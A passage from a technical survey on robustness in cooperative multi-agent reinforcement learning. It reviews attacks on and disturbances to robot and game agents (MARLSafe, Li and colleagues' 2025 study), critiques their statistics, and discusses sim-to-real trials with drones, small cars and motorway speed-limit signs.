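An unaffected agent may be unable to move far enough to offset a compromised agent's deviation. Suppose the cost rises by 0.3 for each unit the compromised agent moves and by 0.1 for each unit the unaffected agent moves. If the compromised agent deviates by 0.1, the cost rises by 0.03, and the unaffected agent would have to move back by 0.3 to cancel the increase. If it can move back only 0.05 in time, it removes 0.005, a sixth of the increase.

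The agents also have to find the response, and the proof assumes they can do so by solving their planning problem again with full knowledge of what the compromised agents are doing. Trained networks with fixed weights can't replan this way. They react to what they observe, usually a step later, and respond usefully only if they learned to during training.

MinMax-C looks for target actions that stay harmful after the other agents make their best small correction. This gives it a modest advantage over an otherwise similar attack that doesn't allow for corrections. Against MAPPO-Lag with three compromised agents, MinMax-C produced a cost of 21.4, compared with 18.6 for the other attack. Across both versions of the attack and all four training methods, 7 of 24 confidence intervals for the difference in cost include zero. In a driving task, the attack worked best when it allowed for corrections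 of only 4% to 6% of the normal spread of an agent's actions.

Zhu and colleagues find that the predicted corrections resemble what the unaffected agents do at the next step, but they don't report how much harm those agents prevent. One could measure this by repeating an attack while the unaffected agents replay their actions from an undisturbed run, and comparing the reward lost with and without the replay. The SAJA results are only suggestive. With one attacked agent, the FACMAC team of three lost 5.2% of its reward and the team of six lost 1.3%. This difference is consistent with teammates compensating, but the larger team also has a second prey to chase and more total reward, so the same loss would be a smaller percentage.

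## Whether robustness to one variable carries over to another

In many of the experiments described so far, researchers trained a team for one kind of error and tested it on the same kind. If the benefit carried over to other kinds, a team that copes with bad sensors would also cope with weak motors, and engineers could run fewer tests. To find out whether it does, researchers have to expose the same teams to several kinds of error and compare the results.

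### Three tests on two StarCraft maps

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced MARLSafe, by their account the first framework to test cooperating agents on more than one variable. They trained QMIX and MAPPO teams on two StarCraft maps, one with the two Stalkers and three Zealots that Lin and colleagues had used and one with eleven Marines. Each team fought an enemy force with the same units, controlled by the game's built-in AI at its hardest level.

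There are three tests, and each disturbs one variable:

- The observation test changes each number in an observation by 0.05, in the direction that makes the agent's preferred action look worse.
- The reward test acts during training. It reverses the sign of the largest 10% of rewards in every episode.
- The action test turns one agent into a "traitor". A separate network controls it and learns to make the team lose, while the other agents' policies stay fixed.

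The table gives win rates over 32 battles.

| Disturbed variable | QMIX, mixed units | MAPPO, mixed units | QMIX, Marines | MAPPO, Marines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Observations | 9.4% | 65.6% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Rewards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Actions | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 0% |

Reversing the sign of a tenth of the rewards made every team lose or draw every battle. Teams in StarCraft earn reward mainly by damaging and killing enemies, and it comes in bursts. Suppose a team wins a battle in 50 steps and earns 20 points, 14 of them in its five best steps. If the rewards for those five steps change sign, the team's total becomes $6 - 14 = -8$ points. A team that never fires gets 0, so running away becomes the better policy. Guo and colleagues add that the agents still lost reward by dying, so they learned to avoid both killing and being killed.

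Which rewards are reversed matters much more than how many. Reversing a random 10% would leave the same battle worth 16 points on average, so the team would still be rewarded for fighting. Selective reversal is especially damaging early in training. If a team lands hits in fewer than 10% of its steps, all of its positive reward is reversed, so it may never learn that fighting is useful.

The trained teams killed between 0 and 0.16 enemies per battle. The QMIX Marines mostly escaped, losing about two of their eleven units on average, but the MAPPO Marines lost all eleven.

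In the action test, the traitor hid behind its team, leaving ten loyal Marines to fight eleven. Once its teammates were dead, it walked forward and died. Guo and colleagues point out that trained teams of ten beat eleven Marines almost every time on a similar map, so they attribute the defeat to the traitor's influence on its teammates. But those teams had trained as ten, while this one, like the team that Lin and colleagues attacked, may never have learned to fight with one member missing.

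These results don't show whether robustness carries over. MAPPO handled false observations far better than QMIX, but the advantage disappeared in the other two tests, where almost every team scored 0% and a real difference between two teams couldn't show up. Guo and colleagues read QMIX's 6.3% in the action test (two wins out of 32) as a sign of better robustness, but two wins against none could easily be luck. The three tests also aren't comparable in strength, so the table doesn't establish that rewards are a weaker point than observations.

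Guo and colleagues make a more convincing argument about security. An attacker can choose which variable to disturb, so a team's safety should be judged by its worst result. By that standard, MAPPO's 65.6% doesn't show that it is safe, because the same attacker could use a traitor instead. The argument applies even more to an attacker who disturbs two variables at once, but MARLSafe doesn't test this.

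### Benchmarks that can combine disturbances

Robust-Gymnasium, the 2025 test suite whose modules disturb each point of a time step, lets users combine these disturbances. Gu and colleagues give the example of a robot with noisy sensors that must also deal with human interference.

Gu and colleagues' multi-agent experiments used a simulated running robot with two agents, each controlling three joints. They compared MAPPO with IPPO, in which each agent learns by PPO on its own, under Gaussian noise in observations, actions or rewards. Both algorithms earned less reward when the noise affected both agents, and MAPPO's reward dropped less when the noise affected only one. They present these results as learning curves, without a table of values. They describe no multi-agent run that combines two kinds of noise, so the published experiments don't answer the question, although the suite could be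 used to do so.

The noise was also present during training and testing, so a lower score could mean that the team learned the task less well, applied what it had learned less well, or both. With a single agent, Gu and colleagues separated the two cases and found that performance fell fastest when the noise appeared only after training. One of their single-agent methods for safe control earned more reward with noise than without, so noise in training isn't always harmful.

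In *OmniPiano* (2026), a newer benchmark that includes multi-agent tasks, simulated robot hands play the piano. Users can combine errors in observations, actions, rewards and physical conditions, and set the size and frequency of each separately. For example, gravity and friction can change at every step or once per episode, while the starting position of the hands changes only at a reset. The musical goal stays the same throughout, which should make it easier to compare the effects of separate and combined errors.

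### Eighteen tasks and thirteen disturbances

The largest comparison, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025, NeurIPS), used four groups of tasks.

| Group | Tasks | What the agents control | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | 6 | Two hands that push, stack or catch objects | about 80 |
| Drones | 6 | Small quadrotors that fly in formation | about 1,600 |
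| Traffic | 3 | Traffic lights, or cars in a convoy | about 1,000 |
| Power grid | 3 | Between 6 and 38 solar inverters that regulate voltage | about 200 |

Li and colleagues call these "real-world environments", but all of them are simulators, some of which use real data or model existing robots. The label fits the traffic group less well, because they excluded its only task based on a real street network, in Monaco. The agents in that task differ from one another in their observations and actions, and the study kept only traffic tasks in which all agents have the same ones.

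The teams trained with MADDPG, MAPPO or HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO that gives every agent its own network. None of them met a disturbance during training. Afterwards each team faced thirteen:

- Six affect observations. They are Gaussian noise, a gradient attack that changes the agent's behaviour as much as possible at each step, and an attack learned over whole episodes. Each of these three hits either all agents or only one.
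- Six affect actions. The replacement actions are random, chosen to be as bad as possible at each step, or learned. Again each of the three hits all agents or only one.
- One changes the environment, for instance the size of obstacles or the demand for electricity. The score is the worst of 50 random draws.

The limit $\epsilon$ is 0.1 when a disturbance affects all agents and 0.2 when it affects one. For observations it bounds the size of the error. For actions it is the probability that the replacement policy takes over:

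$$\tilde\pi = \epsilon\,\hat\pi + (1-\epsilon)\,\pi$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's own policy and $\hat\pi$ the replacement. (The appendix gives one exception, a learned attack that controls its single victim all the time.)

Li and colleagues also varied fifteen hyperparameters, the settings that an engineer chooses before training, such as the size of the networks. They changed one at a time and arrived at 34 variants. With five random seeds, 18 tasks and 27 test settings, this gives

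$$5 \times 27 \times 18 \times 34 = 82{,}620$$

experiments. Most of these are different tests of the same teams. The formula implies 3,060 trained teams, and the whole study took about 230,000 hours on graphics processors.

### Withstanding a disturbance and recovering from it

The 27 settings are one test without disturbance, thirteen of robustness and thirteen of resilience. Li and colleagues define robustness as the average return while the disturbance lasts:

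$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $u$ is a disturbance drawn from the test set and $s_0$ an ordinary starting state. Resilience is the return after the disturbance has stopped:

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t \ge t_u} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $s_u$ is the state in which the disturbance left the team at time $t_u$. From there the team continues with exact observations and actions. Other researchers have often used the two words for the same thing, and the distinction is useful in practice. A drone swarm that drifts in a gust and then re-forms is in a much better position than one that stays scattered.

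Two pairs of drones show how the measures can disagree. In one task, the drones had to reach separate goals while an attack falsified their observations. They got close but couldn't hold their position, and when the attack stopped they flew to their goals without trouble. These drones were resilient but not robust. (The appendix reverses the labels for its two examples, but its description is clear.)

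The other pair shared a goal and handled extra obstacles well, apart from minor collisions. In its resilience test, which began close to the goal, one drone accelerated too hard, overshot and had to come back, and neither drone could settle. Li and colleagues attribute this to "state aliasing", in which nearly identical situations need slightly different responses but the policy does not distinguish between them.

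The second example shows a weakness in the measure. Each team starts its resilience test from the state it reached under the disturbance, so a team that scattered has much farther to go to get back into position than a team that held its formation. A fairer comparison would start every team from the same set of disturbed states.

### What an undisturbed score predicts

Engineers usually tune a team of agents for its performance in an exact simulator. Li and colleagues therefore first tested whether the variants that do best without a disturbance also do best with one. They measured this with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

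The undisturbed score was a good guide to performance under mild disturbances. This correlation weakened roughly linearly as the damage grew, and the strength of that linear trend was 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. The researchers advise that ordinary tuning is enough against small errors, while large ones need methods designed for them.

Measurement may explain some of this weakening. If a disturbance is so severe that nearly every team fails, as in MARLSafe's reward test, the remaining differences in score are mostly chance and so can't correlate strongly with anything. A weak correlation under a severe attack might therefore mean that robustness is a separate skill, or only that no team was robust. Percentages of lost performance alone can't distinguish these two explanations.

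### From one variable to another

Li and colleagues next compared the thirteen disturbances with one another. If the variants that score well with false observations also score well with wrong actions, the correlation between the two sets of scores is high.

Scores correlated more strongly within one kind of disturbance than between kinds. For example, a team's score under Gaussian sensor noise predicted its score under an observation attack better than its score under wrong actions. An analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ by more than the scatter within them would explain, gave F values of 9.53 for robustness and 14.51 for resilience, both with $p < 0.001$. The study concludes that robustness to errors in observations, actions or the environment does not carry over to the other two.

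This conclusion is probably right in direction, but the paper overstates it by calling the three kinds "uncorrelated". The test only establishes that correlations between kinds are lower than correlations within them. A correlation of 0.4 between kinds, for example, would be lower than one of 0.8 within them but still useful to an engineer.

The statistical test also seems to count each pair of disturbances twice. Thirteen disturbances form 78 pairs, but the reported degrees of freedom imply 156 values. If each pair were counted once, the F values would fall to about 4.7 and 7.1. Both would still be significant at the 5% level, although the pairs aren't independent because each disturbance appears in twelve of them.

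A further difficulty is that the scores mix robustness with general skill. Four invented teams illustrate the problem.

| Team | No disturbance | Disturbed observations | Disturbed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| D | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The teams' scores under the two disturbances have a correlation of 0.92. But every team that loses 10 points to one disturbance loses nothing to the other, so the losses have a correlation of −1. The scores correlate positively only because strong teams still outscore weak ones under either disturbance. Li and colleagues rescaled the rewards within each task, which removes differences between tasks but not between strong and weak teams.

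This objection supports their conclusion. General skill raises all the correlations, so if robustness also carried over, the correlations between kinds of uncertainty should be high for both reasons. Correlations of the losses would have been more informative, and the data for them already exist.

The study's experiments do not directly test its claim that policies trained to handle action noise may fail under observation noise, because none of its 34 variants trained against any noise. The differences in robustness were side effects of choices such as the activation function. For teams that did train against wrong actions, the study relies on EIR-MAPPO, whose teams remained vulnerable to false observations. This evidence is more direct, but it comes from a single method.

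### One agent or the whole team

Li and colleagues report a similar result for the number of agents affected. Robustness to a small error in every agent did not predict robustness to a larger error in a single agent. They use this to explain a known problem with M3DDPG. Its agents learn to expect slightly worse actions from all their partners, then fail when one partner behaves very badly.

The explanation is plausible. When every agent makes small errors, each needs wider safety margins, but when a single agent fails, the team has to notice and replace it. A team could easily learn one of these responses without the other.

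The statistics are much weaker here. The F values are 4.36 and 7.00, and the degrees of freedom imply 144 values, exactly the number in the full $12 \times 12$ table of correlations among the twelve observation and action disturbances. That table includes every pair twice. It also includes each disturbance's correlation with itself, which is always 1 and would count as a match within the same group. Removing only the duplicates would lower the F values to roughly 2.2 and 3.5, below the 4.0 needed for significance at the 5% level.

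The error limit also differs, at 0.2 for a single victim and 0.1 when all agents are victims, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the number of victims from the effect of the error size. Testing one agent at 0.1 and all agents at 0.2 would separate them.

### Which algorithm suits which variable

Averaged over all disturbances, MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO were about equally robust, but MADDPG coped better with wrong actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with false observations. MAPPO also beat QMIX in MARLSafe's observation test, so it did better with false observations in two studies that compared it with different algorithms.

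The reason seems fairly clear for MADDPG, which in effect trains under mild action uncertainty. Its agents explore by adding noise to their chosen actions throughout training, so the team keeps reaching the states that unintended actions lead to and has to learn to continue from them. MAPPO and HAPPO explore by sampling actions from a probability distribution that narrows as the policy improves, so late in training their agents rarely see the results of an unintended action.

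Li and colleagues found that the effect of raising exploration noise depended on the task. This doesn't fit very well with the explanation that such noise protects MADDPG, because more noise should then help more. They suggest that too much noise pushes a good policy into poor or unstable situations, which could cancel the benefit.

The study's explanation for robustness to noisy observations is less convincing. It credits the centralised critic of MAPPO and HAPPO, which it says makes learning more efficient and more robust to noisy inputs. MADDPG also has a centralised critic, so this can't explain the difference. PPO's limit on the size of each policy update might explain it, since this could produce policies that react less sharply to their inputs, but the study did not test this.

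An engineer who expects only one kind of fault can use these results. For a robot with both bad cameras and worn motors, the results favor a different algorithm for each fault, and the study does not show which would lose less performance when both faults occur together.

### What the training settings change

In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing hyperparameters had a larger effect than switching between MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO.

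Performance improved, with and without disturbances, when the critic had a higher learning rate than the policy. The learning rate sets the size of the steps in which a network changes, and most software uses the same rate for both. The critic has to estimate the value of a policy that keeps changing. If the policy changes slowly and the critic quickly, the estimates stay nearly up to date, and theorists have proved that some algorithms converge under this condition. The benefit also held when Li and colleagues combined the higher critic rate with other changes.

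"Early stopping" also gave a consistent gain. Despite the name, training runs to the end, and the researchers test the team at intervals and keep the version with the highest sum of cooperation, robustness and resilience. The last version isn't necessarily the best, because robustness often kept changing after ordinary performance had levelled off. Selecting the version this way raised cooperation by an average of 2.9%, robustness by 13.6% and resilience by 2.5%.

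These gains are partly due to selection bias, because the study selects versions by the same scores it reports. Suppose ten versions of a team are equally good and each measured score has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest score will be about $1.5\sigma$ above the average. Selecting on one set of test runs and reporting scores from another would remove this bias. The method also assumes that the designer knows in advance which disturbances to test for.

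Parameter sharing, where all agents use the same network weights, lowered cooperation, robustness and resilience overall, but helped in tasks where the agents are alike. Sharing prevents agents from specialising and can make them all err together.

The paper is inconsistent about whether parameter sharing helps in traffic. The main text lists traffic among the environments where agents need different strategies and sharing does harm, but the appendix describes the traffic agents as alike and reports that sharing helps them. The appendix seems more reliable, since the study had removed the traffic task with unlike agents. The statistical test for sharing also has 162 comparisons, the same number as the tests that cover all three algorithms, which is odd because HAPPO can't share parameters.

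Extra experiments with MAPPO on older benchmarks, all without disturbances, support the advice to share only among similar agents. On a StarCraft map with three Marines, which are much alike, turning sharing off cut the average reward from 18.6 to 11.6. Another test used a simulated running robot with six agents, one for each joint. The joints have different jobs, as with a front ankle and a back hip, and turning sharing off raised the reward from 19,273 to 28,280.

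Li and colleagues also recommend Leaky ReLU, an activation function that keeps a small slope for negative inputs. They advise against generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which blends short-term and long-term estimates of how good an action was, and PopArt, which rescales the values that the critic learns. Both of these standard techniques lowered the scores in their tasks. On the running robot, however, leaving out GAE cut the reward from 19,273 to 6,629.

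Some of this advice depends on what else changes. In an analysis of which changes worked well in combination, a faster critic and leaving out PopArt still had positive effects, while leaky ReLU and leaving out GAE had slightly negative ones. A setting that helps by itself may thus add nothing, or do harm, once others have changed. As with disturbances, the effects of hyperparameters measured one at a time don't necessarily add up.

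With the best settings for each task, cooperation improved by 52.6% on average, robustness by 34.8% and resilience by 60.3%. Elsewhere in the study, percentages measure progress beyond an untrained team:

$$\frac{R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{default}}}{R_{\text{default}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}$$

If the averages use the same scale, the reward that a given percentage represents depends on the task. For example, if an untrained team earns 20, a gain of 34.8% raises the reward from 100 to about 128 where the default settings earn 100, but only from 30 to about 33.5 where they earn 30. The best settings were again chosen using the reported scores, so the true gains are probably smaller.

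### Tuning a method built for robustness

Li and colleagues then asked whether the same settings help a method already designed for robustness. They chose ERNIE, which Bukharin and others introduced in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023).

ERNIE, like Ahmed's training for path-finding agents, penalises a policy when small errors in its observations change its behaviour. The penalty limits the policy's local Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which its output can change with its input.

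The theory behind ERNIE is that smooth policies can be both robust and effective in smooth environments, where similar situations call for similar actions. Not all environments are smooth. The overshooting drones failed because nearly identical situations needed different responses, and penalizing sharp changes in a policy might make such failures more common.

ERNIE with tuned settings improved cooperation by 89.4%, robustness by 65.8% and resilience by 83.0% over ERNIE with default settings. This is better evidence for tuning than the earlier averages, because Li and colleagues chose the settings using teams without ERNIE rather than by the scores reported here. But the tasks were the same, so the settings might do less well on new ones.

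The comparison doesn't show how much ERNIE itself contributes, because both sides use it. It also averages results over all disturbances. ERNIE's penalty concerns only observations, so separate results for wrong actions would have directly tested whether training for one variable helps with another.

Lee and colleagues come a little closer to testing whether robustness carries over, since they tested ERNIE teams on StarCraft against attacks on actions. Their own method, WALL, which trains against such attacks, did better, as one would expect if protection is mostly specific to the variable a team trained for. But WALL also trained against the strongest attack in the test, so it may have done better because its training closely matched the test.

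### Combinations left untested

Li and colleagues advise engineers to evaluate errors in observations, actions and the environment separately, which helps find weaknesses that a single test would miss. But separate tests can't replace a combined one. In the observation-action grid of Agrawal and colleagues, performance fell steeply when both kinds of error were present.

A correlation between scores on separate tests doesn't show how teams will perform when both disturbances occur together. If every team loses exactly 5 points to each disturbance alone, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 1, but each team could still lose 10 points or 70 when the disturbances are combined. Two disturbances could also have uncorrelated scores even if their effects add up when combined.

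The environment test comes nearest to combining different kinds of uncertainty. For the power grid, the quantities it varies include solar output, electricity demand, and a constant bias and scale factor for the agents' actions. By the definitions used here, the bias and scale factor are action errors. The random draws apparently vary all these quantities together, so a team may face wrong actions in a changed environment. However, the study reports only one overall score for the mixture, so the joint loss cannot be compared with the separate ones.

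The thirteen disturbances do not include reward errors. Including them would have required training the teams again, as MARLSafe did. The environment test does vary a few reward weights, such as the penalty for collisions between drones. Changing these weights after training changes the drones' scores but not how they fly, which makes the environment scores harder to interpret.

All 18 tasks are cooperative, including the drone task "swarm vs swarm", in which two groups trade places while trying not to collide. Weak carryover probably does more harm against an opponent, because random faults affect a team's strong and weak points alike, while an opponent who can interfere with either sensors or motors will pick whichever the team handles worse. None of the three test campaigns measured this.

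Li and colleagues could have tested some combinations of errors by running only about 15% more experiments. Their published software adds observation, action and environment errors at separate points, so running two together should be straightforward. They could have paired Gaussian sensor noise with random actions, each affecting either one agent or all of them. Testing these four combinations on the 3,060 trained teams would have taken 12,240 further experiments.

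## From simulation to physical and operational deployment

Almost all the results so far come from simulators. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes that no simulator is perfect and that policies may score highly by exploiting a simulator's errors. The real system doesn't share those errors, so performance drops, and this drop is called the sim-to-real gap. Teams also have a timing problem. *The Holy Grail of Multi-Robot Planning* (2021) points out that robots usually train in lockstep but exchange messages at irregular moments in the real world.

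### Which fault disturbs which variable

| Fault | Variable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor error or delay | Observations | A robot sees its neighbour where the neighbour was a moment ago |
| Motor lag, wear or poor calibration | Actions | A wheel turns more slowly than the policy commanded |
| Poorly specified objective | Rewards | A traffic system learns to post smooth speed limits when its operator wants fewer crashes |
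| Change in friction, load or demand | Dynamics | A drone carries a heavier load than in training |

Some faults can be modelled as changes in either the actions or the dynamics. If a cart becomes 15% heavier, the same force accelerates it 13% less, just as if its motor had lost 13% of its strength. A policy trained with weak motors is therefore partly prepared for heavy loads. Robustness to faults in one variable can carry over to another when the faults have the same physical effect, but camera and motor faults rarely do.

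A poorly specified objective is the hardest of these faults to find in simulation tests, because the policy earns a high score under the same faulty reward it was trained on.

### One delay, several errors

Batra, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*, flew small drones that reached speeds of 4 m/s and accelerations of 7 m/s². Suppose a busy processor on such a drone adds 40 milliseconds between each reading and the motor command based on it. This one fault can disturb all four variables:

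- The drone acts on old readings. If two drones fly straight at each other, the gap between them shrinks by 8 metres per second, so each one treats the other as 32 cm farther away than it is.
- The motors carry out old commands. If the policy switches from full acceleration to the left to full acceleration to the right, the drone keeps accelerating left for 40 ms. Its sideways velocity is then off by 0.56 m/s.
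- The next state depends on earlier commands as well, so the current state and joint action no longer determine its probabilities.
- If the drones keep learning in flight, the penalty for a collision may go to a command that came too late to cause it.

Most experiments with simultaneous noise draw each error independently. But these errors all nearly vanish while the drones hover, and they all grow when the drones manoeuvre, so large errors coincide far more often than they would if they were independent.

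Delay also pushes the readings in a consistent direction, because they always trail the motion. Errors from the random noise in Agrawal and colleagues' work can average out over many steps, but the error from delay does not. In both respects, delay resembles a deliberate attack more than random noise.

If a drone stores its own recent commands and has the length of the delay, it can estimate its current position. But it doesn't have the commands its neighbours issued in the meantime, so the error in their positions is harder to remove.

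Reducing one error can make another worse. Batra and colleagues smoothed the neighbours' positions to reduce noise. A filter that gives the newest reading a weight of 0.2 and its own previous output a weight of 0.8 would cut independent noise to a third. It would also trail a steadily moving neighbour by four readings. At the 100 readings per second that their camera system supplied, that is another 40 ms of delay. (They don't report the weights they used.)

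### Training in many simulators at once

The usual way to prepare a policy for an unknown real system is domain randomisation, which trains it in many slightly different simulators:

1. Engineers list the properties that may differ in reality, such as friction, motor strength and sensor noise.
2. They choose a range or probability distribution for each.
3. The simulator draws a new set of values, typically at the start of each episode.
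4. The agents act under those values, and the learning algorithm updates their policy. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until training ends.
5. The engineers put the finished policy on the real system, usually without further training.

Researchers train policies in many varied simulations, hoping that the real system will resemble one of them. They can vary many properties. For a single small car that steers by camera, *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control* (2020) describes varying the lighting, textures, camera settings, road layout and vehicle dynamics.

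Let $\xi$ stand for one set of values and $p$ for the distribution that the engineers chose. Worst-case training maximises the lowest return in an uncertainty set, while domain randomisation maximises the average return:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[V_{\pi,\xi}\right]$$

Suppose a robot can drive fast, for a reward of 100 on a dry floor and 20 on a wet one, or slowly, for a reward of 80 on either. If 5% of the simulated floors are wet, driving fast earns 96 on average, so domain randomisation produces a fast policy despite its poor result on wet floors. Worst-case training produces a slow policy, which earns 20 points less than the fast one on dry floors. Domain randomisation would also produce the slow policy if more than 25% of the simulated floors were wet. Its result therefore depends on probabilities that engineers often have to guess, while the result of worst-case training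 depends on which conditions they include.

Training for too much uncertainty can also hurt performance. When Qu and colleagues enlarged the uncertainty set in their StarCraft experiments, the win rate under changed conditions first rose and then fell, because the teams became too cautious. However, they also found that robust training sometimes improved performance even in the training environment.

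The teams had trained against uncertain dynamics, but those battles tested them with random noise in the observed positions of enemies. Robustness seems to have carried over from dynamics to observations, although the training rule used there amounts to a lower discount factor, and planning less far ahead may have helped for reasons unrelated to robustness.

### Three small cars

*Transferring Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies for Autonomous Driving using Sim-to-Real* (Candela, Parada and colleagues, 2022) compared different amounts of randomisation on real robots. Three small cars had to drive around a track as fast as possible without leaving it or hitting one another or three parked cars. The researchers trained three policies with MAPPO, one for each column of the table.

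| Parameter | None | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering factor | 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Motor constant | 27 | 22 to 32 | 14 to 40 |
| Gain | 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Trim | 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Random steering error (radians) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

All five parameters concern the motors and steering. Candela and colleagues give four reasons why reality differed from their simulator: the simulated dynamics were simplified, the real cars did not all act at the same instant, the positioning system made errors, and cars of the same design behaved differently. The randomisation covers the simplified dynamics and the differences between cars fairly directly, but leaves out the timing and positioning errors.

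Each of the three learned policies, and a conventional rule-based driver, completed 30 simulated runs and 30 real ones. Each run lasted 40 seconds, so the real tests totalled 80 minutes of driving. The policy trained without randomisation earned the most reward in simulation but the least of the three policies on the real track. The policy trained with medium randomisation earned slightly less in simulation but the most on the real track. The policy trained with high randomisation drove more slowly and left the track least often, but earned less than the medium one. On average, the policies trained with randomisation earned 1.85 times as much reward as the rule-based driver.

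All four differences were present together in the real runs, and the experiment does not separate their effects. There was also only one trained policy for each level of randomisation. The 30 runs show how a given policy varies from run to run, but another policy trained with medium randomisation might have done worse than the one trained with high randomisation.

The trial is also a weak test of faulty sensors, because external cameras located the cars to within 0.5 mm. Speed measurements may have been less accurate, since the system calculated them from changes in position. If it compared successive frames at 120 per second, two position errors of 0.5 mm in opposite directions would change the measured speed by 0.12 m/s, a large error for cars with top speeds of 0.3 to 0.5 m/s. Measured speeds were part of both the observations and the reward, so a small camera error could affect both.

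### Robots that differ from one another

*Towards Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap in Collaborative Multi-Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Peña Queralta and colleagues, 2020) studies nominally identical robots that behave differently. Thirty simulated robot arms practised reaching for an object and pooled their experience to train one shared policy. The arms did not work on the same object, so the experiment tests shared learning more than coordinated action.

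Between 5 and 25 of the arms had faulty sensors or faulty actuators. The error was either a constant 5 mm or a value between 5 and 10 mm that changed at every step. Training withstood the sensor errors better. When half the arms had a constant error of 15 mm, the shared policy still learned the task if the error was in the sensors, but not if it was in the actuators. When the error varied across 25 arms, from 5 to 25 mm, training failed with either type of fault.

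These results do not show that actuator faults are generally worse than sensor faults. A 5 mm actuator offset adds 5 mm to every movement, so the arm has to correct it repeatedly, whereas a 5 mm sensor offset stays the same size. The shared policy also had no input identifying which arm it was controlling. With that information, it could have learned a separate correction for each arm with a constant error. Zhao and colleagues tested sensor and actuator faults only separately and left combinations to future work.

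### Drones trained with sensor and motor noise

Agrawal and colleagues left physical tests of their curriculum to future work as well. The drones of Batra and colleagues come fairly close to such a test, because their simulator had several imperfections at once. It disturbed actions with motor lag and thrust noise, and observations with noise in position, orientation and velocity. The researchers estimated the noise from data on real drones. They trained with PPO at these fixed noise levels, without a curriculum or an attacker, and kept the reward exact.

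The policies then controlled real drones without further training. Four drones hovered near a shared goal or followed a moving one, and eight changed formation or swapped places by flying past one another. Besides the noise, the real drones had to handle air pushed down by drones above them, which the simulator did not model, and their controllers ran at 500 steps per second instead of the simulator's 100. The drones recovered from these air currents and from light collisions. Their network had only about 1,000 parameters because their processors couldn't run a larger one.

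This shows that a team trained with both kinds of noise can fly on real hardware, but not how much the noise contributed, because Batra and colleagues report no real flights by policies trained without it. They also don't report the number of trials or any success rates. *QuadSwarm* (2023), which describes the simulator, again presents randomisation as a way to cover effects that the physics model leaves out.

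One could separate the effects on the same drones by using software to add sensor delay, motor lag, both or neither. Thirty flights per condition would easily reveal a drop as large as the one in the observation-action grid, where 26% of episodes succeeded instead of the 89% expected from the separate effects. A milder interaction would take many more flights to detect, about 250 per condition to reliably distinguish 80% success from 89%.

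### Three drones carrying one load

In a more recent trial, reported in *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Matoses Gimenez and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced faults. They trained three drones to carry a load on cables and turn it to a desired angle. Each drone observes its own state and identity, the load, and the load's target, but not the other drones. The policy chooses an acceleration and a rate of rotation. A separate controller then estimates the pull of the cable from the drone's accelerometer and adjusts the motors to compensate.

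Without faults, the real drones brought the load to within 4 cm of its target, about as close as a centralised controller did, though they took longer (8.4 seconds compared with 6.8). Zeng and colleagues then tested three faults in separate experiments:

- They added 15.4% to the load's mass, partly with objects that could move around. The average position error rose only from 0.60 m to 0.63 m, although the mass distribution had never varied in training. (These errors include the time the load spends travelling, so they are much larger than the final 4 cm.)
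- They took over one drone and commanded it to fly 0.7 m outward, which pulled on the load, and then 0.3 m inward. The other two counteracted the disturbance.
- They made one drone fail in flight, and the remaining two kept control of the load.

In the second test, surprisingly, a policy that could observe all the drones failed when one of them behaved differently, while the policy that observed only the load still worked. With less information, the drones using the load-only policy had not learned to rely on a partner's normal behaviour. In EIR-MAPPO's Bayesian approach, by contrast, agents watch their partners to judge whether to trust them.

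Much of the robustness of Zeng and colleagues' system comes from its low-level controller, which corrects many action errors before they affect the load and leaves the learned policy with fewer variables to handle. But the controller and the policy are not fully independent. If the accelerometer reads 0.5 m/s² too high in one direction, the controller misjudges the cable's pull and the drone's acceleration is off by about the same amount. If the drone also uses this sensor to estimate its velocity, the policy receives a false observation at the same time. The three tests do not include this combination of errors.

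*CrazyMARL* (2025) addresses the same kind of task, but its policy commands the motors without an intermediate controller and relies on extensive domain randomisation for robustness. Comparing the two designs under the same pairs of faults would show whether correcting action errors separately also helps when the sensors are wrong.

### Speed limits on a motorway

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these deployments, in which 67 agents set speed limits along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. Each agent controls one road sign and can choose 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The system began operating on 8 March 2024 and made about 35 million decisions in its first six months, or one per sign every 30 seconds.

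The researchers trained eight agents with MAPPO on a simulated seven-mile stretch where 5% of drivers obeyed the signs. They then tested the policy on a simulated 17-mile stretch with different traffic and different rates of obedience. Before letting the policy change the real signs, they ran it on live sensor data and refined the safety rules around it. This step tests how a policy responds to real observations, but it can't test the policy's effect on drivers.

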